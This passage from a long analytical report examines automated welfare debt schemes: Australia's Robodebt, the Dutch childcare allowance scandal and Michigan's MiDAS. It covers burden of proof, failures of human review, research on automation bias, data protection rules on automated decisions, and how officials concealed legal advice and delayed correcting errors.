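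Amato's lawyers similarly argued in Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) that the scheme reversed the burden of proof by making former recipients show that they had been entitled to their benefits. The Commonwealth argued that officials could infer from Amato's failure to respond that she "did not dispute" the averaged figures. Her lawyers replied that her silence showed only that she had not contacted the department. She had never seen the figures, so she could hardly have disputed them.

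The lawyers also contrasted social security law with income tax law. Australian tax law makes a notice of assessment conclusive evidence of what a taxpayer owes, except in special proceedings where the taxpayer can prove a different amount. Parliament can therefore shift the burden of proof to citizens, but the social security legislation has no equivalent provision. Taxpayers also know in advance that they must keep records for several years, whereas Centrelink, at least when Robodebt began, advised people on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

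On 25 November 2019, before any hearing, the Commonwealth conceded that it had acted unlawfully when it averaged Amato's income, added the penalty and took her tax refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). Two days later the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Justice Davies found "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption that Amato had earned her income evenly, as The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reported. Probative material is evidence that makes a fact more or less likely.

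The orders in Amato's case were made by consent, so they carry less authority than a judge's ruling after full argument, and the court never had to rule on the burden of proof as a separate question. But the court's wording leaves little room for the Commonwealth's defence, because if Amato's silence had been evidence that the average was right, the official would have had some probative material. The Commonwealth also admitted later, in the first class action, that it had no proper legal basis for averaged debts in general, according to Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*.

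### Proving every cost in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority could make a stronger legal case for requiring proof from claimants. Parents were applying for help with childcare costs, and applicants normally have to show that they qualify. The authority paid the allowance in advance and settled the final amount after the year ended. By then, parents had to be able to show what they had spent, including their own share of the bill. Asking for this was reasonable because parents had the contracts and bank statements.

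The injustice lay in how the tax authority treated incomplete proof. Under its "all or nothing" approach, a parent who could document eleven monthly payments but had lost the receipt for the twelfth could forfeit the whole allowance.

This meant that parents could lose the whole allowance over a small gap in their records. If a careful parent has a 95 per cent chance of being able to document any one month's payment, and the months are independent, the chance of documenting all twelve is 54 per cent. Such parents could prove 95 per cent of their costs on average, yet nearly half of them would lose the allowance. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee concluded that for years parents "never had a chance".

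A parent could fail this test without having misled anyone. But if the tax authority attributed the missing receipt to malice or gross negligence, the parent also lost the chance to repay in instalments.

### Michigan's questionnaires

Michigan's unemployment agency could treat a claimant's failure to answer its MiDAS questionnaire as fraud. The questionnaire asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Claimants had ten days to reply, but the agency put many of the questionnaires in online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

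Silence is even weaker evidence of fraud than of an overpayment, because fraud requires intent. In the same example of 1,000 mismatches and 300 real overpayments, suppose 60 of the overpaid people had lied and the rest had made honest mistakes. If 40 per cent of every group fails to reply, 400 people are silent, but only 24 of them committed fraud. A rule that treats silence as fraud would be wrong about the other 376, or 94 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the agency's actual error rate for fully automated findings was 85 per cent.

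The questionnaire could also harm people who answered it. Someone who chose a badly worded option about why they had claimed might unknowingly supply the "evidence" of intent. A human investigator could have asked what the person meant, but a fully automated process had no such step.

### The case for asking claimants

The agencies had good reasons to involve claimants. People on benefits must report their income, and they usually know which weeks they worked. Asking them first is often quicker and cheaper than writing to employers, and Carney called it "simple good common sense". It also spares businesses some paperwork, an advantage Australian officials claimed for Robodebt. The government also has a legitimate interest in recovering money it paid by mistake, since the law limits how much each person should receive.

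The law gives this position some support. In *McDonald*, Justice Woodward said that when only one party knows certain facts and fails to produce evidence of them, a decision-maker may draw a conclusion unfavourable to that party. Civil courts can go further and enter a default judgment against someone who ignores a claim. On this view, a welfare agency should not have to do more than a court does when someone fails to respond.

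The people Robodebt targeted had usually reported their earnings each fortnight already, as the law required. But the instructions for calculating debts let officials use averaged tax data as evidence, while they could use a person's own fortnightly reports only if someone had verified them. The department was entitled to doubt those reports, since people can misreport their income, but it replaced the only evidence it had of what they earned in each fortnight with a guess based on averages.

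The demand for records also came late. A worker who had followed Centrelink's advice and thrown away payslips after six months could do little when a letter arrived five years later. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some workers did not want to ask a former boss, perhaps because they had parted on bad terms or were embarrassed about having been on benefits. The department had chosen when to investigate and had not told people to prepare for such a check, so it is hard to see why claimants should bear the risk of missing records.

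Australian law already limited some of these demands. The department could require a former recipient to give a statement about something that might have affected their payments, but only if it had arisen within the previous 13 weeks. Amato's lawyers argued that Robodebt avoided this limit by making people explain income from years before. In 2016, the government had also abolished the six-year limit on court action to recover such debts. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended restoring the six-year limit because it saw no reason to treat welfare recipients differently from other debtors.

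The comparison with default judgments does not help the department much either. Courts generally want proof that the claim reached the defendant, and a defendant who never received it can ask the court to reopen the case. In Amato's case, the department had a returned letter that should have made officials doubt they had the right address.

Above all, the department could get the facts without relying on the claimant. It could require employers to hand over payroll records and banks to hand over records of deposits. Once it did so in Amato's case, the case took two weeks. That is only one example, and her employer was still in business and had kept its records. Checking hundreds of thousands of cases this way would have been expensive, and the department would probably have had to go back to checking only the largest and most suspicious mismatches. That would have reduced the promised savings,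 but those savings were not evidence that any particular person owed money.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews of welfare payments in 2017, told the Commission that some officials believed they could rely on tax office data when an employer could not be found, the Goulburn Post reported. Bundy agreed that averaging could produce inaccurate figures. A missing payroll record makes a debt harder to prove without making the average more accurate.

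### Cooperating and disproving

Much of the agencies' case supports a duty to cooperate, under which claimants must answer honestly, hand over the records they have and say where others might be. Robodebt imposed a duty to disprove, under which the claimant loses if those records fall short. The two can look alike when someone replies promptly with a full set of payslips, but they lead to different results when something goes wrong:

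| Situation | Duty to cooperate | Duty to disprove |
|---|---|---|
| The letter goes to an old address. | The agency looks for the person and asks the employer for records. | The debt stands. |
| The person replies but has lost the payslips. | The person names the employer and bank, and the agency contacts them. | The debt stands. |
| The person receives a lawful demand for information and ignores it. | The agency may penalise the refusal, but still needs evidence of the debt. | The debt stands. |
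| No fortnightly pay records survive. | The agency drops the claim, or limits it to what other evidence supports. | The debt stands. |

An agency could enforce a duty to cooperate by fining someone who deliberately ignored a lawful demand, and might reasonably treat the refusal as one piece of evidence against them. But it would need to know that the person had received the demand and could have answered it. Amato had not received the demand and could not have answered it, yet the department charged her a penalty.

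Sometimes other evidence will support part of a claimed debt. Carney suggested that if only bank records survived, Centrelink might calculate a minimum debt from the wages paid into the person's account. Wages after tax are lower than the gross earnings the law counts, so this would tend to favour the claimant. Officials would be working from real payments, though they would still need to match the deposits to the right fortnights.

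The state would lose some money under this approach. If no useful records survived for any of the 400 silent people in the earlier example, dropping every claim would leave 120 real debts uncollected. Pursuing every claim would collect those debts but also demand money from 280 people who owed nothing. An agency can reduce the state's loss by checking mismatches within a few months, while people still have their payslips and employers can still be found.

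## How was human review lost, and how much does it protect?

Before Robodebt, if a claimant had lost their payslips, a compliance officer in Australia's Department of Human Services might read the file and ask the employer for pay records. Officers did about 20,000 of these reviews a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. They chose the files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment.

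### The steps that Robodebt removed

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people the Royal Commission had referred for investigation, lists the steps of the automated process that replaced these reviews. No step required an official to decide whether the mismatch meant anything. The department had removed officers from the process to save money, and managers told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website.

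An officer reading the file might have caught several of the faults that barnoldlaw lists from the Commission's overview. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it treated some allowances wrongly. It also failed to match employers' names and so counted the same earnings twice, the error behind the invented $2,400 letter.

Officers stopped being responsible for checking debts before they were removed from the process. In July 2015, more than a year before the online system went national, the department began a manual version of the scheme. Staff still handled these cases, but they could now raise a debt from tax data alone if the person did not respond. The use of averaging grew dramatically under the manual version, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). By 27 January 2017, after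 four months of national use, the online system had produced debts calculated by averaging for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those it had covered.

Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, then restored part of the human role. From early 2017 a staff member had to take a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. The Commission accepted that Tudge partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image.

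Some figures suggest that the changes of 2017 helped. About 20 per cent of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 ended in no debt, compared with about 48 per cent under the next version of the scheme. But the department changed other things in the same months, and the later figure may include unfinished reviews, so the manual step cannot account for the whole increase. More than half of all debts were also still based on averaging. A year after Tudge's change, an official averaged Deanna Amato's income within an hour of an unanswered phone call and reached the same result the program would have produced.

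### What frontline staff told the Royal Commission

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, worried that the new process did not gather enough information to investigate a mismatch properly. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and the department's compliance help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A year later, the head of the department emailed staff that its way of assessing income had not changed, and Taylor wrote back that she was being misled. Senior officials met her and assured her that they were considering her suggestions, but she retired in July 2017 convinced that nothing would change, according to The Canberra Times.

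Another Centrelink worker took similar concerns to a journalist in January 2017. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a summary of the worker's claims, including that officers were "not allowed to check" the automated results against evidence the person or employer had already provided. The worker also described instructions that made it harder for officers to correct errors. The Commission thought the manual step introduced soon afterwards tacitly confirmed some of what staff had reported.

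The problem outlasted Robodebt's first online version. A Senate committee text reproduced in barnoldlaw (2022) cites the case of a disability pensioner with an acquired brain injury as an example of staff being unable to override automated processes. The advocates who supplied the case had an interest in showing the agency at its worst, but the case fits what the staff had described.

Anonymous submissions to the Commission give a harsher picture. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) quotes one former employee who remembered managers telling staff to "shut up and just do our job". Another wrote, "I stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong". A third recalled the department cancelling a $10,000 debt in under an hour after the client threatened suicide. If that account is accurate, somebody had the power to cancel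 a debt quickly, but ordinary evidence of error was not enough to make them do so.

Nobody could cross-examine these anonymous writers, and people with bad experiences were more likely to come forward. The Commission did not assume that the staff it heard from were typical. Taylor's evidence is stronger because she had put her objections in writing years before any inquiry.

Managers also had reasons to keep the number of reviews high. Karen Harfield, who ran customer compliance, learned by about September 2016 that the department was averaging more people's income than it had intended. The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports that she told the Commission senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget required a large number of interventions. Officers who took longer to establish that someone owed nothing therefore made that number harder to reach.

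The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs programs, that managers review and respond to their feedback, and that senior executives spend some time serving the public. These measures could stop a bad scheme earlier, but they would not by themselves let an officer stop a particular debt.

### Michigan's missing investigators

In Michigan, the decision that most needed a person was whether a claimant had intended to deceive, but MiDAS could make it without an investigator weighing the claimant's explanation. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants alleged that the process allowed no real fact-finding and gave them no proper chance to dispute the accusation.

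Even when staff took part, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, so about 9,900 people were falsely accused in cases that involved an employee. The figures do not cover what each employee did. Some may have examined the claimant's reasons, while others may only have passed the case to the next step.

Michigan later changed its law so that a discrepancy identified by a computer is not enough for a finding of fraud. An employee must examine the facts and independently decide that the person acted intentionally. Because the decision must be independent, an employee who merely confirmed the program's conclusion would not meet this requirement.

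### Presence, authority and use

Dutch caseworkers remained involved throughout, checking by hand the childcare benefit applications that the risk model scored highest, writing to parents and judging their documents. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model gave them no reason for a high score. Without one, a caseworker could not tell whether an application had been flagged for a suspicious invoice or for the parent's nationality.

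Caseworkers also lacked the authority to make repayments proportionate. If a caseworker believed that a parent had honestly paid most of the bill, they could accept another receipt, but the "all or nothing" rule forbade them from reducing the repayment to match the missing part. An individual caseworker could hardly defy a reading of the law that their employer supported and that the highest administrative court also supported until October 2019.

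On other questions officials did have discretion, but discretion protects people only if officials are willing to use it in their favour. Here they used it against parents. They had to decide whether a mistake amounted to malice or gross negligence, and they often treated mistakes as fraud. The Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service blamed this harshness on budget cuts and the "business cases".

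Human involvement can therefore fail in different ways, depending on the decision:

| Decision | Was a person present? | Could they reach a different result? | Did they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS fraud finding made by computer alone | No | No | No |
| Robodebt review completed online, late 2016 | Rarely | Seldom | Seldom |
| Averaging of Amato's income, 2018 | Yes | The department could have asked her employer for records | No |
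| Dutch repayment under "all or nothing" | Yes | Not in practice, until October 2019 | No |
| Dutch finding of malice or gross negligence | Yes | Yes | Too seldom |

The Dutch committee recommended giving people a right to personal contact with the government, which would guarantee that they could reach a person. It also recommended that enforcement always take account of individual circumstances. The second recommendation is the one that would have helped a parent with one missing receipt.

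### How many minutes are left?

Suppose 50 officers each have 1,600 working hours a year for reviews, and that a thorough review takes four hours. Together they have 80,000 hours, or 4.8 million minutes, which is enough for 20,000 cases. If the number of cases grows and the number of officers does not, the time for each one shrinks quickly:

| Cases a year | Minutes for each case | Officers needed for four-hour reviews |
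|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 240 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 48 | 250 |
| 400,000 | 12 | 1,000 |
| 1,040,000 | Under 5 | 2,600 |

The staffing numbers are invented, but the caseloads are realistic. The 20,000 cases match the department's old yearly total, and 1,040,000 is 20,000 letters a week for a year. Robodebt's second version carried out 681,292 reviews in about 20 months, or roughly 400,000 a year. In twelve minutes, a reviewer might be able to open a file and read the program's result, but would not have time to ring the person, wait for an employer's records and match them to the right fortnights.

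Better software can save some of this time, for example by putting the relevant documents on one screen. An agency can also give the full four hours to the 20,000 most doubtful cases and drop the others, as the department did before Robodebt. It cannot thoroughly review every case with the staff it had when there were a fiftieth as many cases. Extra staff add review time only once they know what to look for. The department brought in temporary workers, but some staff told the Commission that they lacked the training to give correct advice or support distressed people.

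### What experiments show about human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that the evidence does not support the assumption that people can provide this oversight, because they are generally bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that such policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe and by letting agencies and vendors blame the official overseeing the algorithm.

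Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent for the least experienced and about 45 per cent for the most experienced, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

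Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) is weaker evidence against this than it first seems. The paper reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, on a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that could cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This comparison cannot show that people resist bad advice, since they may follow both equally uncritically.

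The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice selectively. Its participants, who were members of the public, were more inclined to accept a negative prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from a person or a machine. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the childcare benefits scandal, then fresh in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but untested, and such alertness may fade. Evidence that officials follow advice selectively therefore has to come from outside these experiments.

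In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) gave 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany advice from an AI system on lending or hiring. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the system.

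Human judgment still improves decisions in many settings. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in some bail cases and not in others. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. But following the algorithm alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw the assessment.

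A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether staff notice errors in real work. The county's child welfare hotline used a program to score the risk to each child, and for a time staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The workers could check the score against information from the calls and the families' records.

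Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) help to explain these mixed results in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

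Robodebt clearly involved a task that people did better than the automated system. An officer with fortnightly pay records could calculate the true debt, while averaging nearly always gave a different figure. Laboratory averages therefore don't show that the department lost little when it stopped officers from checking. Green's warning applies more strongly to systems whose errors officials cannot independently detect.

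### When does the law count a person as involved?

European data protection law has long restricted decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and seriously affect someone. An organisation could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced. The European Union's Court of Justice blocked one version of this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

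The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise people could be left unprotected, because the lender could not explain the score and the company that could explain it would not be responsible. The same reasoning could apply to a welfare agency that buys risk scores from a vendor, if its officials nearly always act on them. It fits the Dutch model less well, because a high score there led to a manual check, and the outcome depended largely on the parent's documents and the "all or nothing" rule.

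The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced a general ban on automated decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with rules that allow most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. People must be able to learn about a decision, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

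Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. An agency that can describe its officials' involvement as meaningful avoids the special safeguards for automated decisions.

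The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in the UK, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. According to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), the draft expects human reviewers to know what the system's result is based on, and to have genuine power to question it or decide differently. It does not count rubber-stamping a recommendation as human review.

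By this standard, a Robodebt officer who could not check a result against the evidence already on file would probably not have been meaningfully involved. The official in Amato's case is harder to classify, because they may well have understood how averaging worked and had the power to ask her employer for records, but didn't ask. A regulator that looked only at job descriptions and system permissions would miss this problem.

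These tests also don't protect anyone from a harsh rule that officials apply themselves. Under data protection law, a Dutch caseworker who read every document and then reclaimed a whole year's allowance over one missing receipt was meaningfully involved in the decision. The parent needed a different rule or an official with the power to depart from the existing one.

### Conditions for effective review

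Even a conscientious reviewer corrects an error only if several conditions are met in the same case. Suppose 100 false debts reach a team of reviewers. The files contain evidence of the error in 80 cases, and the team has time to read half of those files properly. The reviewers notice the problem in 30 of those 40, but managers refuse to let them cancel ten of the debts, so they cancel only 20. The other 80 people still receive a false demand. Giving reviewers full authority would spare only ten more people, because the team would still miss the other 70 errors.

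Reviewers need authority over the decision that causes the harm. They offer little protection if they can correct a name but not cancel a debt, or if they need permission to cancel a debt but not to approve one. When Amato rang about her debt, an official could remove one fortnight from the calculation but left the average in place for the rest. Robodebt reviewers would have needed the power to reject averaging in an individual case and leave the debt at zero until better evidence arrived.

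Reviewers should have information the program did not use, such as payslips or a conversation with the claimant. Otherwise they can only check the arithmetic. The order in which they see the evidence may matter too. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, for instance by asking for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, although people liked them less. An agency could therefore have officers form a view from the file before they see the program's figure, at least in a sample of cases.

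The time reviewers have for each case depends on the budget, so an agency should work out how many minutes each case needs before it decides how many to open. Reviewers' pay, promotion and job security should not depend on the number of debts they raise or the money they recover. It is reasonable for managers to measure output to see whether staff are working hard, but a review that clears an innocent person should count as much as one that finds a debt.

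A record of disagreements between staff and a program allows others to check whether human review is working. It can show that staff rarely overrule the program, as happened in Poland. Job centres there used a program to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to Niklas (2019) in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*. Clerks had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors, and tended to regard the program as objective.

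A low override rate does not prove that reviewers are failing, since a good program should need few corrections. An agency could test its reviewers by adding files with known mistakes and counting how many they catch, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff examine. It would not send anyone a letter based on the test files. It could also have a second officer redo a random sample of cases without seeing the program's answer.

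Reviewers should record their reasons whenever they disagree with the program, including when a manager overrules them. Taylor's objections in 2016 went to a supervisor, a help desk, an assistant director and a director. If every compliance officer had logged such objections in one place, and someone outside the compliance branch had read them, the department could have counted how many officers objected to the same rule.

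## Why did governments resist correcting the errors?

When an agency has issued false debts, someone has to find the error, and the agency then has to admit it and repair the damage. Large organisations are slow at all three steps even when everyone means well. But slowness cannot be the whole explanation, because officials in Australia and the Netherlands had received written warnings about the central errors years before their governments acted.

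### Finding the error

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation. In 2014 a Social Services lawyer advised that debts calculated by averaging income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 a Human Services manager received Social Services' objections and sent them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed every reference to averaging from the draft brief for the minister. Later that year, officials drafted a brief about the disappointing pilots for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but never sent it. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission thought that either she preferred to hear such news orally or her staff were afraid to deliver it.

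In January 2017, while Campbell was on leave, her stand-in asked for legal advice on averaging. The Commission found that Campbell told officers to stop working on the request because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful. The next year Social Services asked a law firm, Clayton Utz, whether averaging was lawful, and received an unfavourable draft opinion on 14 August 2018. An assistant director with long-standing doubts gave her branch manager a folder of all the legal advice. The department paid the firm's bill but never had the opinion finalised, and it was still raising unlawful debts more than a year later.

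A draft is easier to ignore than a signed opinion, which someone would normally have to show to a minister. The Robodebt Royal Commission thought the branch manager may have "dithered" over this draft until she left the department, but did not find that anyone left it unfinished as a tactic. It recommended that departments either finalise a draft opinion within three months or record why they will not. Under that rule, Social Services would have had to do one or the other by mid-November 2018, a year before the government stopped averaging.

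Human Services also learned of the error from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. When Terry Carney ruled against averaging in March 2017, the department's own lawyers concluded that he had made no error of law and that the department had no grounds to appeal. The department could have changed its practice or asked a court to settle the question, but instead it treated the ruling as if it concerned only one person.

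The department could keep using averaging after losing at the tribunal because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on social security. The department did not tell other tribunal members about the adverse rulings, or that it had chosen not to appeal them. Each new claimant therefore had to make the case against averaging anew, and when some members accepted the method, the department could say that the tribunal was divided. If 60 of 100 claimants won with this argument, the department would cancel 60 debts, whereas one loss in court could cast doubt on hundreds of thousands. In 2018, a departmental lawyer noted that an appeal would undermine the scheme's "whole approach". The Commission doubted officials' suggestion that they had avoided appeals to spare claimants stress, and found that keeping the rulings from other tribunal members broke the government's duty to litigate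 fairly.

The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee found that officials at the Dutch social affairs ministry had warned as early as August 2013 that reclaiming a whole year's childcare allowance was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a senior lawyer at the tax authority, wrote an internal memo about parents who had used a childminding agency under suspicion. She concluded that the authority had treated them wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and the public learned of it only in 2020.

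In Britain, by contrast, the Department for Work and Pensions received automatic alerts from tax records when people on carer's allowance appeared to have earned too much, but for years it examined only about half of the alerts. The allowance goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. In 2024–25 it paid £81.90 a week, but a carer who earned even slightly more than £151 in a week lost the whole payment for that week.

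A carer who earned £1 a week too much for a year would have gained £52 and would owe £4,258.80. If an official had acted on an alert after four weeks, the debt would have been £327.60. Liz Sayce, who led an independent review for the government, reported in November 2025 that most of these overpayments came from confusing rules and poor administration rather than dishonesty. She also found that the department's guidance on averaging irregular earnings had not followed the law. This error was the reverse of Robodebt's, because officials had refused to average earnings in some cases where British law allowed it. The government accepted most of her recommendations and promised to reassess about 200,000 cases. The debts grew without any need for concealment because the department had the alerts but did not assign enough staff to them.

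### How two departments misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about Australian government agencies. The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* reports that social security complaints to the office almost doubled between October and December 2016. The Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in early 2017. On 16 January, its staff met Social Services officials who knew about the 2014 legal advice but did not mention it.

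The officials then asked the same lawyer for new advice. This time she wrote that the department could use averaging as a last resort. The Commission found that this advice was wrong, that the lawyer probably knew it was wrong, and that a colleague had pressured her. When the Ombudsman's office asked in February about the scheme's legal basis, staff drafted a reply with both pieces of advice attached. A deputy secretary removed the 2014 advice.

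The attempt partly failed because Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Scott Morrison signed in 2015, which referred to a need for new legislation. The Ombudsman's office asked about the discrepancy, and on 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice, incorrectly explaining that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with the legal concerns. The head of Social Services then signed a letter stating that the scheme complied with the law, without checking whether this was true.

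The Ombudsman gave the letter considerable weight in his April 2017 report and published it as an appendix. Both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme, and officials told a new minister that the Ombudsman had endorsed its accuracy. The departments were in effect presenting their own assurance to the public as an independent watchdog's finding. A citizen who trusted Robodebt because of the report would have had a sensible reason for that trust, even though it was not warranted.

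Louise Macleod, a senior official in the Ombudsman's office, first saw some of the withheld documents while giving evidence to the Commission. "It annoys the hell out of me," she said. But her office also made mistakes. It had received the 2014 advice before it published its report, yet it did not get its own legal advice or use its powers to compel answers. It also let departmental officers believe they could negotiate the report's contents.

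Much the same thing happened two years later, when the Ombudsman drafted a section about the scheme's legality for a follow-up report. Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell at Human Services, asked him to remove it. She told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he agreed to take the section out. Two weeks later, on 27 March 2019, she received a draft opinion from the government's lawyers that a claimant had good prospects of winning a case about averaging, but she did not tell the Ombudsman.

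### Admitting the error

That claimant, Madeleine Masterton, had sued in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. An agency that withdraws or corrects one person's debt can argue that the court has nothing left to decide, and it can keep using the same method on everyone else. The Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging, first in Masterton's case and then in Deanna Amato's.

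The lawyers who wrote the March opinion had recommended getting further advice, possibly from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. The answer took nearly eight months to stop the practice:

| Date in 2019 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 March | Government lawyers advise in draft that Masterton has good prospects. |
| About five months later | Human Services sends its questions to the Solicitor-General. |
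| 24 September | The department receives the Solicitor-General's opinion. |
| 29 October | The minister, Stuart Robert, learns of it. |
| 7 November | Social Services receives it. |
| 19 November | The government announces that it will stop raising debts from averaging alone. |

The department probably carried out tens of thousands of reviews during this delay. Robert kept defending the scheme in public, and the Commission found that he cited accuracy statistics he knew could not be right. He said that cabinet ministers have to support government policy, but the Commission replied that nothing obliges them to make false statements of fact. Leon recalled recommending an apology and Robert answering that the government would "double down". The Commission thought Robert probably used those words, but took them to mean that the government would find other ways to recover debts and would not admit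 fault.

In late 2019, some Dutch parents who had asked the tax authority for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee accepted that governments may sometimes withhold officials' personal policy views, but it found that ministries had stretched this exception too far and had supplied incomplete or late information to get a particular legal or political result. On 11 November 2019, the responsible minister had promised parents their complete files within a month. *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026), the Tweede Kamer's record of a parliamentary debate on 4 March 2026, includes an MP's complaint that parents were still waiting 2,304 days later.

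The courts made the Dutch error harder to admit. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government, supported the "all or nothing" approach for years, and lower courts generally followed it. When parents accused tax officials of breaking the law, the officials could cite judgments that the approach was lawful. The Dutch authority therefore had a much better excuse than Australia's Human Services, which had been losing on the central legal point and hiding the results.

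The law had not forced judges to approve such harsh results, since the Council of State changed its position in October 2019 by reinterpreting the existing legislation. In November 2021 the court published a review of its own rulings, which concluded that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long, and its chair apologised. Such a review is unusual for a court, but it came after the parliamentary committee had already blamed the judges, and it could not reverse the losses of families whose cases were over.

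Michigan's unemployment agency admitted its errors sooner, by reviewing its fraud findings and refunding money, but it was much more reluctant to accept that it owed people anything else. In 2015 Grant Bauserman and other claimants brought a class action in the state courts over wages and tax refunds the agency had seized. The state first argued that they had sued too late because the deadline ran from the agency's notices, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that it ran from when the agency took their property. The state then argued that people could not claim damages for this kind of breach of the state constitution, and lost four to three in July 2022.

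In the separate federal case, *Cahoo*, agency officials claimed immunity from personal lawsuits. In 2019 an appeals court rejected that defence against the claim that they had denied people a fair process, at least at that early stage. None of these defences required showing that the claimants had committed fraud. Governments are entitled to raise them, and a legal deadline can protect public money from claims too old to check. But because of these defences, people who had done nothing wrong spent seven years litigating over whether a court could compensate them.

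### Repairing the damage in Australia and Michigan

Human Services stopped averaging in November 2019 but kept collecting debts it had already raised. *ServicesAus' tech systems made robodebt worse* (Sadler) describes the Ombudsman's investigation into how this happened. The computer system did not record which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to open the files one at a time. It also could not separate Robodebt debts from a person's other debts, and the agency did not want to freeze them all. The agency therefore took money from people for some months although it knew that many of their debts were probably unlawful.

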